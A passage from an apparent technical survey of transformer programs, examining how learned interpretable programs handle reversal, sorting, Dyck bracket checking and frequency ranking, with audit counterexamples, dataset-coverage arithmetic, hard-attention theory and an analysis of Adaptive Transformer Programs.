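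The lookup table also has an advantage in training. It is trained as a small ordinary neural network, which the extraction script converts to a table only at the end. An attention head has to learn a discrete choice of variables and a discrete predicate, both through the temperature scheme. Attention may therefore be hard to learn with this training method but not in transformers generally. Weiss and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers to reverse sequences without this difficulty.

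### How much the experiment supports

The constraints allow a solution to reversal, since the program exists and anyone can check it by hand. It needs fewer layers and heads than the trained models use, so a lack of capacity cannot be the obstacle. In the experiment, training could usually complete the solution from a good starting point. Together, these facts strongly suggest that the problem at this size is finding the solution.

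Three runs per condition are enough to establish the largest differences. If two conditions were identical, all three runs of a particular one would still beat all three of the other one time in twenty, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. But the worst run with every component set by hand beat the best fully random run by 56.7 points, and the fully random runs were within a point of each other, so this difference is very unlikely to be luck. Smaller gaps are much weaker evidence. With only the second head's predicate random, two runs beat the best fully random run by about 14 and 16 points, but the third fell below all the fully random runs.

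The training schedule also limits the conclusion. These models trained for 100 epochs, while the main experiments used 250. If the temperature fell over the same range, it fell two and a half times as fast per epoch, and some of the failed runs might have succeeded with slower annealing. The published scores also cover only the final programs. Some of the soft models may have learned the solution and then lost it as their choices became discrete, as happened with double histogram.

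*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) proves that training can miss an available solution in a related task. It constructs weights that let a simplified transformer perfectly solve a planning task over a graph. Training the model to predict only the next token pushes its attention away from the pattern it needs, while training it to predict several tokens ahead leads it to the solution. The proof follows the training process, whereas the reversal experiment only compares final scores. The proof also shows that a better training signal can sometimes remove this kind of obstacle without a larger model.

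Friedman and colleagues argue that optimisation is the main obstacle for transformer programs in general, not only for reversal. Reversal is an unusually favourable case for that argument because its hand-written solution is so small. The reference programs for the bracket tasks have six layers, so they do not show that the shallower 2023 models were large enough to contain a solution.

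## Sorting

Sorting turns [3, 1, 2, 1] into [1, 1, 2, 3]. Unlike in reversal, a value's destination depends on all the other values. Test scores are still close to perfect. The best 2023 model had a token accuracy of 99.83%, Sochirca and colleagues got 99.98% with a model of the same size, and Oosterlaar and colleagues got 100% with a single layer. But when Lee and colleagues ran 35 sorting models on every possible input, only one made no mistakes.

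### Comparing and counting

For each value, the RASP solution by Weiss and colleagues counts how many values are smaller and how many equal values come earlier. The sum gives the value's place in the sorted output, and a second attention step copies the value there.

| Input position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Smaller values | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal values that come earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
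| Output position (sum plus 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

This method requires two "less than" comparisons, one between values and one between positions. A predicate allows only one match per query value, so it can't express either comparison directly.

When there are only a few symbols, counting them is easier. A numerical head whose predicate matches every query value with 0 returns the number of 0s in the input at every position, and other heads can do the same for the other symbols. The counts determine the answer, since an input with two 1s, one 2 and one 3 can only sort to [1, 1, 2, 3]. Standard transformers seem to use this shortcut as well. When Weiss and colleagues removed one of the two layers their solution calls for, average accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.0%, and a single layer with two heads reached 99.9%. Attention in the one-layer models was fairly even across the input, which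 suggests they had learned to count symbols.

The reference program by Lee and colleagues also sorts by counting. It has three layers, each with one numerical head per symbol. It counts each symbol, adds the counts into running totals and uses a lookup to find the symbol for each position. For [3, 1, 2, 1], the running totals for symbols 0 to 4 are 0, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Position 3 therefore gets a 2, the first symbol whose total reaches 3.

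A single layer is enough, though, because the final classifier can do the rest of the work. Let c₀ to c₃ be the counts of symbols 0 to 3. At position p, give label v the score

v(p − ½) − Σ (v − s)cₛ, summed over all symbols s smaller than v.

Moving from label v − 1 to label v changes the score by p − ½ minus the number of values smaller than v. The score therefore rises while fewer than p values are smaller than v, and then falls, so it peaks at the correct label. At position 3 in the example, labels 0 to 4 score 0, 2.5, 3, 2.5 and 1, so the program correctly outputs 2.

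This takes four numerical heads in a single layer and no lookup tables. Oosterlaar and colleagues' perfect-scoring one-layer model may have learned it, although its score alone isn't enough to confirm it. The models in the audit had three layers with eight numerical heads each, which is more than enough for a correct program.

### What one learned program does

Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program with two layers of four heads, about 300 lines of Python excluding the classifier's weights. It scores above 99%, but they found that it uses a collection of heuristics rather than either method above.

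One of the program's first-layer heads uses the position as its query and the tokens as its keys. It selects a 1 at positions 1 and 2 and a 4 at positions 3 to 6, if the input contains that token. The head then copies the selected token, and if it is a 1 or a 4, the classifier raises the score of the matching label at that position.

This evidence is useful but seldom enough to determine the answer. The table shows how often the value in question is the right answer across all inputs with six values.

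| Output position | Value the head selects | Right answer, all inputs | Right answer, inputs that contain the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 4 | 34% | 47% |
| 6 | 4 | 74% | 100% |

Only the last row is conclusive, because 4 is the largest symbol and must come last if it appears. Even that row is conclusive only for full-length inputs. The head returns the same result for one 4 as for three, so other parts of the program must provide the information about repeats.

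Friedman and colleagues found a more elaborate mechanism by pausing the program partway through a test input in an ordinary Python debugger and inspecting its variables. A second-layer head copies the output of a first-layer head, and together they carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. Neither head compares the sizes of two values. The pair could help to detect repeats, because a position that receives a token from the other end of the input can combine it with nearby tokens. How much the pair contributes to the final answer is harder to tell, since the classifier adds the pair's evidence to that of all the other heads and lookup tables.

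A program like this can score very well because its weights only need to suit the common inputs. For example, a hypothetical program might sort every input correctly except those in which some symbol occurs five or six times, where it gets one value wrong. Only 130 of the 19,530 possible inputs are of this kind, so across all inputs the program would have a sequence accuracy of 99.3% and a token accuracy of 99.88%, which is higher than the best 2023 score. It would still fail on all 130, most of which are trivial to sort by comparing values.

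### Six 3s

The best sorting model in Lee and colleagues' main training grid had 100% sequence accuracy on its sampled test, but the audit's solver found an input that the extracted program sorts incorrectly. Given six 3s, the program returns [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3].

The input contains no 1. This program chooses a label for each position separately, so its output need not contain the same values as its input. A program that sorted by moving values could put them in the wrong order, but it could not output a value missing from the input.

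The program may have chosen a 1 because 1 is a much more common first sorted value than 3. Of the 15,625 inputs with six values, 3,367 have a 1 in that position and only 63 have a 3. A classifier trained on random inputs will therefore favour small labels at position 1 unless the evidence from the heads is strong enough to overcome this bias. This explanation is a guess, because Lee and colleagues did not trace the error through the program.

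They also trained the same configuration from five seeds and ran each hard model on all 19,530 inputs. The models got 4, 9, 9, 13 and 20 of them wrong, an average of 11, or about one in 1,800. A test set of 2,000 distinct inputs drawn uniformly at random from these will miss all nine failures of a typical model about 38% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 240 models makes such a miss more likely.

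### How much of the task the training data covers

The 2023 protocol requires more distinct inputs than exist at this size. This assumes that the 2023 models used the same inputs as the audit, which the printed sorting program confirms. Its only labels besides the markers are 0 to 4, and its inputs have at most eight tokens, including markers.

Sochirca and colleagues say they draw strings until the number of distinct ones reaches the requested size. For sorting, this would never finish, because the requested size exceeds the 19,530 possible inputs. But they also report results for reversal, which has the same inputs, with requests of 50,000 and 100,000 examples, so the code they ran must have accepted repeats or stopped with fewer examples. Lee and colleagues likewise note that the number of examples used depends on duplicates and on how the script splits the data. For frequency ranking,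 which has far more possible inputs, a request for 20,000 examples left 16,200 (81%) for training.

Applying the same split to sorting gives quite different pictures, depending on how the script treats duplicates.

| How the script builds the dataset | Share of all possible inputs in training | Share of test inputs also in training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses every possible input once | 81% | 0% |
| Draws 20,000 inputs evenly, removes repeats | 52% | 0% |
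| Draws 20,000 inputs evenly, keeps repeats | 56% | 56% |
| Picks a length first, then symbols, keeps repeats | 26% | 79% |

In the last two cases, a test score partly measures how well the model fits its training data. In the first two, every test input is new, but most are rearrangements of training inputs, because the 19,530 inputs have only 461 different sorted outputs.

Memorising whole inputs cannot explain the high scores, though. Sochirca and colleagues still got 99.85% accuracy when they requested only 5,000 examples, and the training set in that run held at most about a fifth of all possible inputs. But if those examples were an even sample, about 98% of the remaining inputs would have been rearrangements of a training example. The result therefore shows that the model had learned to ignore the order of the input most of the time, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could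 sort a combination of values it had never seen.

The training set covers inputs with many repeats least well. Five different symbols, with one of them appearing twice, can be arranged in 360 orders, so the training set will contain many examples of any such combination. Six 3s have only one order, so if that input lands in the test set, or the script never draws it, the training set contains no example of that combination.

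### Attempts at repair

Adding high-count inputs to the training data had fixed the histogram task in all five seeds, so Lee and colleagues tried it on sorting, first making these inputs 45% of the examples. All five retrained models then sorted six identical values correctly, but they made more mistakes overall. Models trained with smaller shares of high-count inputs did even worse on average.

Next, they built examples to resemble the remaining failures, with five or six values of which one appears three or four times and the others once. This also left errors in every seed, including some on identical values. Finally, they combined both kinds of special example with a deduplicated set of random inputs. The table gives the number of wrong answers among all 19,530 inputs, with each row's five runs ordered from best to worst.

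| Training data | Wrong answers in five runs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs only | 4, 9, 9, 13, 20 | 11.0 | 9 |
| 15% high-count inputs | 31, 62, 67, 85, 262 | 101.4 | 67 |
| 30% high-count inputs | 16, 29, 128, 397, 579 | 229.8 | 128 |
| 45% high-count inputs | 33, 34, 47, 49, 76 | 47.8 | 47 |
| 30% resembling earlier failures | 13, 15, 22, 51, 67 | 33.6 | 22 |
| 30% combined, duplicates removed from the rest | 0, 1, 2, 4, 68 | 15.0 | 2 |
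| 50% combined, duplicates removed from the rest | 1, 5, 14, 16, 22 | 11.6 | 14 |

Lee and colleagues suspect that repeated copies of hard examples had pushed distinct inputs out of the training set. Simple arithmetic shows how. Only 30 possible inputs consist of a single repeated symbol (five symbols at six lengths). If the 45% recipe used the same mix as the histogram repair, 27% of all training examples would be copies of those 30 inputs, or nearly 150 copies of each. If the random part of the training set was drawn uniformly and repeats were kept, it would then cover about 37% of the possible inputs instead of 56%.

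The student results fit this explanation, since fewer distinct inputs do seem to mean more errors. If the test inputs resembled the full set, 99.98% accuracy with the standard request would correspond to about 22 wrong values across all 19,530 inputs, and 99.85% with 5,000 examples to about 170. Histogram may have avoided the problem because a single counting head treats all inputs alike, so the model can learn the rule from fewer distinct examples. A sorting program that combines many partial rules can lose more accuracy when it has fewer distinct examples to learn from.

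However, displacement can't fully explain the failures. The 15% and 30% recipes should have displaced fewer inputs than the 45% recipe, but they had more failures on average. Results also varied between seeds, from 16 to 579 wrong answers with the 30% recipe, so five runs per recipe are too few to rank the recipes reliably.

The combined recipe at 30% looks better by its median than by its mean because one of its five seeds had 68 failures. Of the other four, three beat their counterparts trained on random inputs and one tied. One seed produced a model that is correct on every non-empty input that fits into its eight positions, but the same seed made 14 mistakes when the share was raised to 50%. Lee and colleagues say they picked this one success from about 30 exploratory runs, and they do not regard it as a reliable repair.

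## Checking brackets: the Dyck languages

A Dyck language is the set of balanced strings of brackets, and the number in its name is the number of bracket types. Dyck-1 has only round brackets, and Dyck-2 adds curly ones. The program must label every prefix of the input T (balanced), P (incomplete but still valid) or F (invalid). Later brackets can't undo an error, so every label after the first F is also F.

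Most of the published per-token scores are above 99%, but many of the labels are easy. On Dyck-2, a program could miss many of the harder errors and still score almost as well.

### What a correct program has to track

Dyck-1 needs only a running count of depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets. The label is F if the depth has ever fallen below zero. Otherwise, the label is T when the depth is zero and P when it is above zero.

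A transformer program can check brackets in two layers if a head can attend to its own position as well as earlier ones. In the first layer, one numerical head counts the opening brackets so far, another counts the closing brackets, and a lookup table compares the two counts. In the second layer, a categorical head looks for any earlier position where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones. The classifier can then choose the label.

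Counting doesn't work for Dyck-2. The string `({)}` is invalid because `)` comes while `{` is still open, but it passes a counting test, since closing brackets never outnumber opening brackets of the same type and both types end up balanced. A program has to compare each closing bracket with the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Ordinary code would keep the open brackets in a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed.

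A transformer program has no stack, but it can number the brackets by level instead. The level of an opening bracket is the depth just after it, and the level of a closing bracket is the depth just before it. In a valid string, the partner of a closing bracket is the nearest earlier bracket with the same level. Here is the method on `({})(}`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
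| Bracket | `(` | `{` | `}` | `)` | `(` | `}` |
| Depth afterwards | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partner of closing bracket | | | `{` at 2 | `(` at 1 | | `(` at 5 |
| Same type as partner? | | | Yes | Yes | | No |
| Label | P | P | P | T | P | F |

Once earlier layers have computed the levels, a single categorical head can find a bracket's partner. Heads on the bracket tasks can't read later positions, so the closest match is also the most recent one. Friedman and colleagues mention searching for the most recent opening bracket at the same depth as a use for a more general attention module, which they left out, but the existing module can do this search when it has the levels.

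The method needs at least three layers because the head that finds partners must come after the layer that counts, and another head must then carry any mismatch to later positions.

### A learned circuit for adjacent brackets

Friedman and colleagues print one circuit from a learned Dyck-2 program, which detects an opening bracket followed immediately by a closing bracket of the wrong type. It has three parts:

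1. A first-layer head matches each position with the one before it and copies the bracket there.
2. A lookup table reads the current bracket and the copied one. It returns 13 for `(}` or `{)`, and 0, 4 or 7 for every other pair. These numbers are arbitrary category names.
3. A second-layer head searches for a 13 and copies it, which makes the error visible at later positions.

For `({)}`, the table returns 13 at position 3, and the second head copies this flag to position 4.

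At position 3 alone, the second head searches for a 4 instead of a 13. If the input begins with `(}`, the table flags the error at position 2, but this head doesn't carry the flag to position 3, so another part of the program has to supply the F there. Searching for a 4 may still be useful, because the pairs that give a 4 include `))`, and two closing brackets among the first three always make the prefix invalid. But `){` also gives a 4, and `(){` is a valid prefix, so a 4 suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

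An adjacent mismatch always makes a string invalid, so a 13 is never a false alarm. However, the circuit misses other kinds of error.

| Input | Error | Does the circuit flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| `(}` | Wrong type, adjacent | Yes |
| `({)}` | Wrong type, adjacent | Yes |
| `())` | Too many closing brackets | No |
| `(()}` | Wrong type, with a balanced pair in between | No |

A depth count would catch the third error. To catch the fourth, the program must match brackets that are not next to each other, so it needs a different circuit.

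The complete programs are the longest among the seven 2023 tasks. Pruning cut the best Dyck-1 program from 9,975 lines to 892 and the best Dyck-2 program from 5,406 to 733. The programs are probably this long partly because variables on these tasks have 16 possible values instead of 8, so a table with two categorical inputs has 256 entries instead of 64. Much of the code is repetitive. In the circuit above, fifteen of the second head's sixteen query values share one branch. The Dyck-1 program is longer even though Dyck-1 is the simpler language, perhaps because the best Dyck-1 model had eight heads per layer and the best Dyck-2 model had four.

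### Where the high scores come from

| Study and method | Metric | Dyck-1 (%) | Dyck-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Token accuracy | 99.30 | 99.09 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues, original method | Labelled "accuracy" | 99.69 | 97.98 |
| Lai-Dang and colleagues, adaptive method | Labelled "accuracy" | 99.93 | 98.14 |
| Lee and colleagues | Token accuracy | 99.89 | 99.35 |
| Lee and colleagues | Sequence accuracy | 98.60 | 95.75 |

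Lai-Dang and colleagues' adaptive method improved on their own baseline by less than a quarter of a percentage point on each task. Differences this small are weak evidence of a real improvement when results vary between seeds.

The sampling method makes many labels easy to predict. Half of the inputs start with a balanced string, with any remaining positions filled by random brackets, and the other half are entirely random. Half of these random strings begin with a closing bracket, so about a quarter of all inputs are invalid from the first bracket and labeled F at all fifteen positions. In uniformly random strings of fifteen brackets, about 70% of Dyck-1 labels and 88% of Dyck-2 labels are F.

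The training data can cover much more of the input space for Dyck-1 than for Dyck-2. Dyck-1 has only 32,768 possible inputs (2¹⁵), so 16,000 distinct training examples would include about half of them. Dyck-2 has more than a billion (4¹⁵), so nearly every test input is new.

A program can score well on Dyck-2 without fully checking bracket types. Suppose it counted depth while ignoring type, and used the circuit for adjacent mismatches. It would label a prefix F if closing brackets had ever outnumbered opening ones or if an adjacent mismatch had occurred, so it would wrongly accept `(()}` as balanced. On uniformly random strings, it would still get 98.5% of labels and 94.2% of complete answers right. It would do better on inputs that begin with a balanced string, because fewer brackets remain in which an error can occur. If the lengths of those balanced strings were spread equally over the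 even numbers from 2 to 14, its overall scores would be about 99.0% and 95.5%.

The best Dyck-2 model in the main grid of Lee and colleagues scored 99.35% and 95.75%, but these scores are weak evidence that it can match brackets at a distance. The model also has only two layers, too few for the level method. However, it does not behave exactly like the hypothetical program, because its failed answers contain about 2.3 wrong labels on average, while the program's would contain about 3.4.

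The adjacent-mismatch circuit uses no numerical heads, which may help explain why token accuracy on both bracket tasks stayed above 99% in the 2023 experiment without such heads.

### Two counterexamples

Lee and colleagues found inputs of the same length as the training examples on which the extracted programs fail. The Dyck-1 program fails on a string with more closing than opening brackets. It labels the last position P, but the correct label is F. Comparing the two counts is basic to this task, and the program gets it wrong despite having four layers, twice as many as the counting method above needs.

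The Dyck-2 program makes a different kind of mistake, in which it detects an error but fails to carry it forward. At position 8, a closing curly bracket appears when a round bracket must be closed first, and the program correctly returns F. At the next position it returns P, although nothing can make the string valid again.

The 2023 circuit shows how such a lapse could arise. Its lookup table detects a mismatch at one position, and a separate head has to pass the result on, but that head follows a different rule at position 3. A similar exception at position 9 could make a program's label revert from F to P. This explanation is unconfirmed because the counterexample comes from a different program and Lee and colleagues did not trace its cause.

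The average scores suggest that failures on Dyck-1 are often isolated wrong labels. The best model gets 0.11% of labels wrong, or 0.0165 per input, and fails on 1.4% of inputs, so a failed answer has about 1.2 wrong labels on average. A program that missed an error and never recovered would usually get many labels wrong in a row.

### Adding layers

The hand-written reference programs for both bracket tasks have six layers, but the models in the audit's main grid had at most four. Lee and colleagues therefore trained six-layer models to see whether more depth would help. Each layer had 16 heads and eight lookup tables, and training lasted 251 epochs. The table gives the sequence accuracy of the final hard models on 2,000 test inputs, from best to worst.

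| Task | Best in main grid (%) | Five six-layer runs (%) | Six-layer mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 98.60 | 97.55, 97.20, 96.05, 94.95, 90.15 | 95.18 |
| Dyck-2 | 95.75 | 96.50, 91.70, 86.50, 84.40, 81.90 | 88.20 |

None of the Dyck-1 runs matched the best grid model. One Dyck-2 run beat it by 0.75 percentage points (15 of 2,000 test inputs), a difference small enough to be chance. That run still failed on 70 inputs.

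The comparison is somewhat unfair to the deeper models, because each grid score is the best of 240 runs and the six-layer score is the best of five. Still, the results show that training can fail to find a known solution even when the model has enough layers to implement it. For Dyck-1, there was little reason to expect extra depth to help, since two layers are already enough for a correct program. The deeper models also have 144 heads and lookup tables that must all converge to discrete choices during annealing, which may make training harder.

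### What theory says about hard attention

In hard attention, each query reads exactly one position, as in a categorical head. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer of fixed size with only hard attention cannot recognise even Dyck-1 at every length. The proof fixes some of the input symbols so that the heads attend to them, and the output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however long the input is. Hahn also makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing brackets, so that the string can still be balanced or unbalanced depending on symbols that do not affect the output.

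Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022), in *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers*, showed the same limit in a different way. They proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can simulate any such transformer, using a fixed number of gate layers and a size that grows polynomially with the input. Circuits of this kind cannot test whether a string contains equal numbers of two symbols, so they cannot recognise Dyck-1 either, because a Dyck-1 recogniser could be used to perform that test. Adding n opening brackets before a string of n brackets, and n closing brackets after it, ensures that the depth never falls below zero within the original string. The longer string is therefore balanced exactly when the original has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

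The problem becomes easier if the nesting depth has a limit. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) constructs a hard-attention network that recognises strings with a depth of at most D, using D + 1 layers. Each layer cancels the innermost matching pairs, so the brackets around them become neighbours. In `(()}`, the first layer would cancel `()`, and the next would compare `(` with `}` and find the mismatch. The learned circuit also compares neighbours, but it doesn't cancel anything first. Fifteen brackets can contain at most seven nested pairs, so the hard-attention network would need eight layers to handle all strings of that length.

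Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023) showed in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* that hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when heads may read only one side of each position and the model has no position numbers. Star-free languages are those that can be defined by combining simple patterns with "or", "not" and "followed by", without unlimited repetition, and they include Dyck languages of bounded depth. Heads that always choose the most recent match are sufficient, which is close to the rule that categorical heads follow on the bracket tasks. Yang and colleagues also proved that adding layers always increases what these transformers can express, although the six-layer experiment shows that training may not use the extra expressive power.

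Friedman and colleagues suggest, citing work by Hahn and by Hao and colleagues, that transformer programs may be less expressive than standard transformers. The limits in the cited work apply only to programs whose heads are all categorical, and only when the input can grow without bound, so they do not rule out a correct program for a string of fifteen brackets.

Numerical heads do not satisfy the assumption behind the proofs, because their output depends on every matching position. Hao and colleagues note that hard attention can recognise Dyck-1 if it averages over tied positions instead of choosing one. Yao and colleagues use a similar idea in a two-layer soft-attention network that first computes the depth and then finds the most recent open bracket at that depth. With numerical heads, the counting method for Dyck-1 and the level method for Dyck-2 also work at any length with a fixed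 number of layers. But the variables and lookup tables must grow with the input, so a program of fixed size still has a maximum input length.

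## Ranking symbols by frequency

In frequency ranking, the model must list each distinct symbol once, most frequent first, with ties in order of first appearance. For [5, 4, 5, 4, 1], the answer is [5, 4, 1].

Transformer programs do worse on ranking symbols by frequency than on any other task in the 2023 suite. The best program Friedman and colleagues found has a token accuracy of 75.69%. In the 2026 audit, Lee and colleagues raised this to 82.89%, but their best program gets only 16.45% of complete answers right.

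### Why ranking is harder than counting or sorting

Numerical heads count the symbols, but the program must then compare the counts, which predicates can't do directly. It must also determine where each symbol first appears. The histogram and sorting tasks don't require this, because input order doesn't affect the counts or sorted values.

Ties are also common. Of the 279,936 possible inputs with seven values, only 14,496 (about 5%) give every symbol a different count, and the rest require at least one tie-break.

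The RASP solution by Weiss and colleagues counts each symbol, marks its first occurrence and sorts the marked symbols by count. It needs three layers, with two heads in the first and one in each of the others. The task was also hard for standard transformers of about this size. The best of four scored 95.99%, the lowest score on any of the RASP tasks. However, the inputs were much larger, with up to 100 values drawn from 26 symbols.

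Weiss and colleagues then trained another transformer with an extra penalty whenever its attention differed from the pattern in their hand-written program, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Training for 250 epochs instead of 100 may have helped, but the result shows that a standard transformer can represent a solution that ordinary training did not find.

### Most answers contain a mistake

An input with seven values has 4.33 distinct symbols on average, so about 38% of the output scored for token accuracy is filler. If the best audited program gets all the filler right, it gets about 1.2 of the 4.33 real entries wrong, or 28%.

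The best audited program gets 16.45% of inputs completely right. A program that ordered the counts perfectly but ignored the tie-break rule, always putting the lower-numbered tied symbol first, would get 28.6% of seven-value inputs completely right and a larger share of shorter ones.

However, the imaginary program's token accuracy would be only 71%, so the trained program must be doing more than counting without tie-breaks. The trained program gets few answers completely right, but its failed answers contain only about 1.4 mistakes each, compared with about 2.8 for the imaginary program.

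Sequence accuracy also varied between seeds, from 6.7% to 19.1%. Lee and colleagues chose their best program by token accuracy, so its sequence accuracy isn't the highest in that range.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

Lee and colleagues traced one of this program's errors through the code. For the input [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], the program returns [4, 4, 1] instead of [4, 3, 1]. The symbols 4, 3 and 1 appear four times, twice and once, so a tie did not cause the error.

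One first-layer numerical head uses the position as its query and the tokens as its keys. With simpler names, the relevant part looks like this:

```python
def symbol_to_count(position, token):
    if position in {1, 2}:
        return token == "4"
    # further branches handle the other positions

matches = select(tokens, positions, symbol_to_count)
count = aggregate_sum(matches, ones)
```

At output positions 1 and 2, the head counts the 4s in the input and correctly returns 4. At position 2, the classifier's scores for the correct answer and the chosen one are as follows.

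| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| All other variables | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

The other variables give 3 a slightly higher score than 4. The count lowers both scores, but it lowers the score for 3 by about seven points more, so 4 ends up with the higher score.

The weights may reflect a reasonable rule of thumb that 4 is more likely to belong near the top when there are more 4s. This works for first place but not for second, because a symbol that fills four of seven places must rank first. A single weight can't capture this, because its effect always grows in the same direction as the count rises. The classifier also uses the same weights at both positions, so other variables have to lower the score of 4 at position 2, and on this input they don't lower it enough.

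We can't tell from the trace whether the program would have been right without this count. Answer 1 also scored higher than the correct answer, with a total of 10.887, and the published breakdown doesn't list the count's effect on that score separately. Later heads and tables may also use the count, so subtracting its direct contribution isn't the same as removing it from the program.

A second program, trained on data with more ties, also fails on this input, but it returns [4, 1, 1]. At position 2, one of its heads correctly counts two 3s, but this count takes 8.129 points from answer 3 and adds 2.142 to answer 1. The other variables put answer 3 ahead by 5.5 points, so the count again reverses the order. Answer 4 finishes only 0.005 points behind answer 1, so the second program nearly repeats the first one's mistake.

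Both programs have 96 heads and lookup tables and more than 2,000 lines of code. Lee and colleagues explain these particular errors but don't claim to have worked out either program's overall method.

### What a correct program costs

The reference program that Lee and colleagues wrote for this task has only two layers. Its heads count each symbol and find where that symbol first appears. A lookup table then takes these values, along with the output position, and returns the right symbol.

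The table uses the most resources because its size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the sequence length and V is the number of symbols. With N = 8 and V = 6, N^V is 262,144, and doubling the sequence length multiplies it by 64.

The trained models couldn't have learned this reference program, because each of their lookup tables reads only two variables. Unlike the short program for reversal, it therefore doesn't show that these models could represent a solution.

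A different design avoids the huge table by comparing two symbols at a time:

1. At the start marker, numerical heads count each symbol and categorical heads find its first position. The closest match to the start marker is always the first occurrence.
2. For each of the 15 pairs of symbols, one table compares the counts, another compares the first positions, and a third decides which symbol goes first.
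3. More tables add up how many symbols rank ahead of each one.
4. Heads copy the results to every position, and a final table for each symbol checks whether its rank matches the position. The classifier rules out symbols that don't appear in the input.

This takes about 75 two-input tables spread over six layers. The number of tables grows roughly with the square of the number of symbols, and the size of each grows with the square of the length, so the total size grows far more slowly than N^V. But the largest models in the audit's main grid had four layers with eight tables each, or 32 in total. A more compact design might fit, so it is unclear whether these models failed because of training or because they were too small.

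### The changes in Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang and colleagues report that their three changes raised accuracy on frequency ranking from 76.44% to 80.80% and shortened the program from 1,334 lines to 894.

The first change in Adaptive Transformer Programs is to how the model settles on discrete choices. The original method adds random noise to the options' scores, then turns them into shares with the softmax function. Softmax always gives every option a positive share, while an alternative, sparsemax, can give weak options exactly zero. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives shares of about 57%, 35% and 8%, and sparsemax gives 75%, 25% and 0%. The new method starts with softmax and shifts towards sparsemax as the temperature falls.

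The second change gives each categorical head a second attention pattern. The first pattern still comes from a predicate, but the second comes from learned real-valued scores for each query and key. A gate blends them:

A = g × A_predicate + (1 − g) × A_score

A small neural network sets g to a value between 0 and 1 based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicate's attention pattern and a reference pattern. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The aim is to rely more on the scores when the predicate's choice is uncertain.

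The third change adds position information to the numbers that numerical heads sum, which could be very useful for ranking. Suppose a symbol at position i contributed 1 + 1/2^i instead of 1. In [5, 4, 5, 4, 1], the sums would be 2.625 for symbol 5, about 2.31 for symbol 4 and about 1.03 for symbol 1. The whole-number part gives the count, and the fraction breaks ties correctly because the earliest position outweighs all later ones combined. Nothing in the paper shows that a trained model found this method, but the new heads make something like it possible.

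The drawback is that the sums no longer have to be whole numbers. Friedman and colleagues had left learnable numerical inputs out of their design partly because they might prevent the extraction script from listing every possible input to a lookup table.

### Which changes helped

Lai-Dang and colleagues trained a separate model for every combination of the three changes.

| Softmax-to-sparsemax training | Blended attention | Position-aware sums | Accuracy (%) | Lines |
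|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 76.44 | 1,334 |
| Yes | No | No | 73.61 | 920 |
| No | Yes | No | 77.34 | 896 |
| No | No | Yes | 76.26 | 1,028 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 78.25 | 850 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 75.01 | 939 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 78.62 | 938 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80.80 | 894 |

Blended attention raised accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.9 to 5.8 points. The new training scheme raised accuracy when combined with blended attention but lowered it otherwise. Position-aware sums made almost no difference alone but raised accuracy by 2.55 points when added to the other two changes.

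Each combination has only one result, so the smaller differences could be chance. In the audit, five runs of the unmodified method that differed only in seed spanned 1.5 points. The full 4.36-point gain is larger than that, but it depends on a weak baseline. Sochirca and colleagues reached 82.07% with the unmodified method and the best 2023 configuration, which is higher than the full adaptive model's score.

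They also ran the task with five different dataset sizes and scored between 79.3% and 81.7%. All six of their scores beat the 75.69% that Friedman and colleagues got in the best of about forty runs. This is unlikely to be luck, so the studies probably differ in their data or scoring. That makes the 80.80% figure hard to compare with anything except the baseline in the same paper.

### The gate and the extracted code

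If extraction is exact, the blended attention should also appear in the code. However, Lai-Dang and colleagues describe the extraction as essentially unchanged and don't explain how to convert the gate. The adaptive code they print, from a double histogram program, contains only ordinary predicates, with no gate or scores.

They argue that the gate shapes the predicates during training and that the effect is visible in the finished code. But the code can match the model exactly only if the scores no longer affect which position each head selects, which would be true if g reached 1, for example. The paper reports no check of this and no comparison between the model's answers and the code's. The 80.80% may therefore be the accuracy of a neural network that the printed code only partly reproduces.

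The gate's design adds to the doubt. The reference pattern starts out uniform and moves towards the predicate's choice as the temperature falls. At the final temperature of 0.01, the uniform part makes up only about 0.3% of the reference pattern, so the pattern almost matches the predicate's choice on every input. The gate therefore receives nearly the same number each time, and its output is nearly constant, so in the finished model it can hardly respond to uncertainty.

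The line counts reported by Lai-Dang and colleagues and by Friedman and colleagues aren't comparable. Lai-Dang and colleagues count active components rather than printed lines of Python. These components are the branches and return statements in predicates, the calls that select and aggregate, and the steps that compute the classifier's scores. Lookup tables and the scores used in blended attention aren't included. Friedman and colleagues measured the length of the formatted code, which was 1,880 lines for their best ranking program and 666 after pruning.

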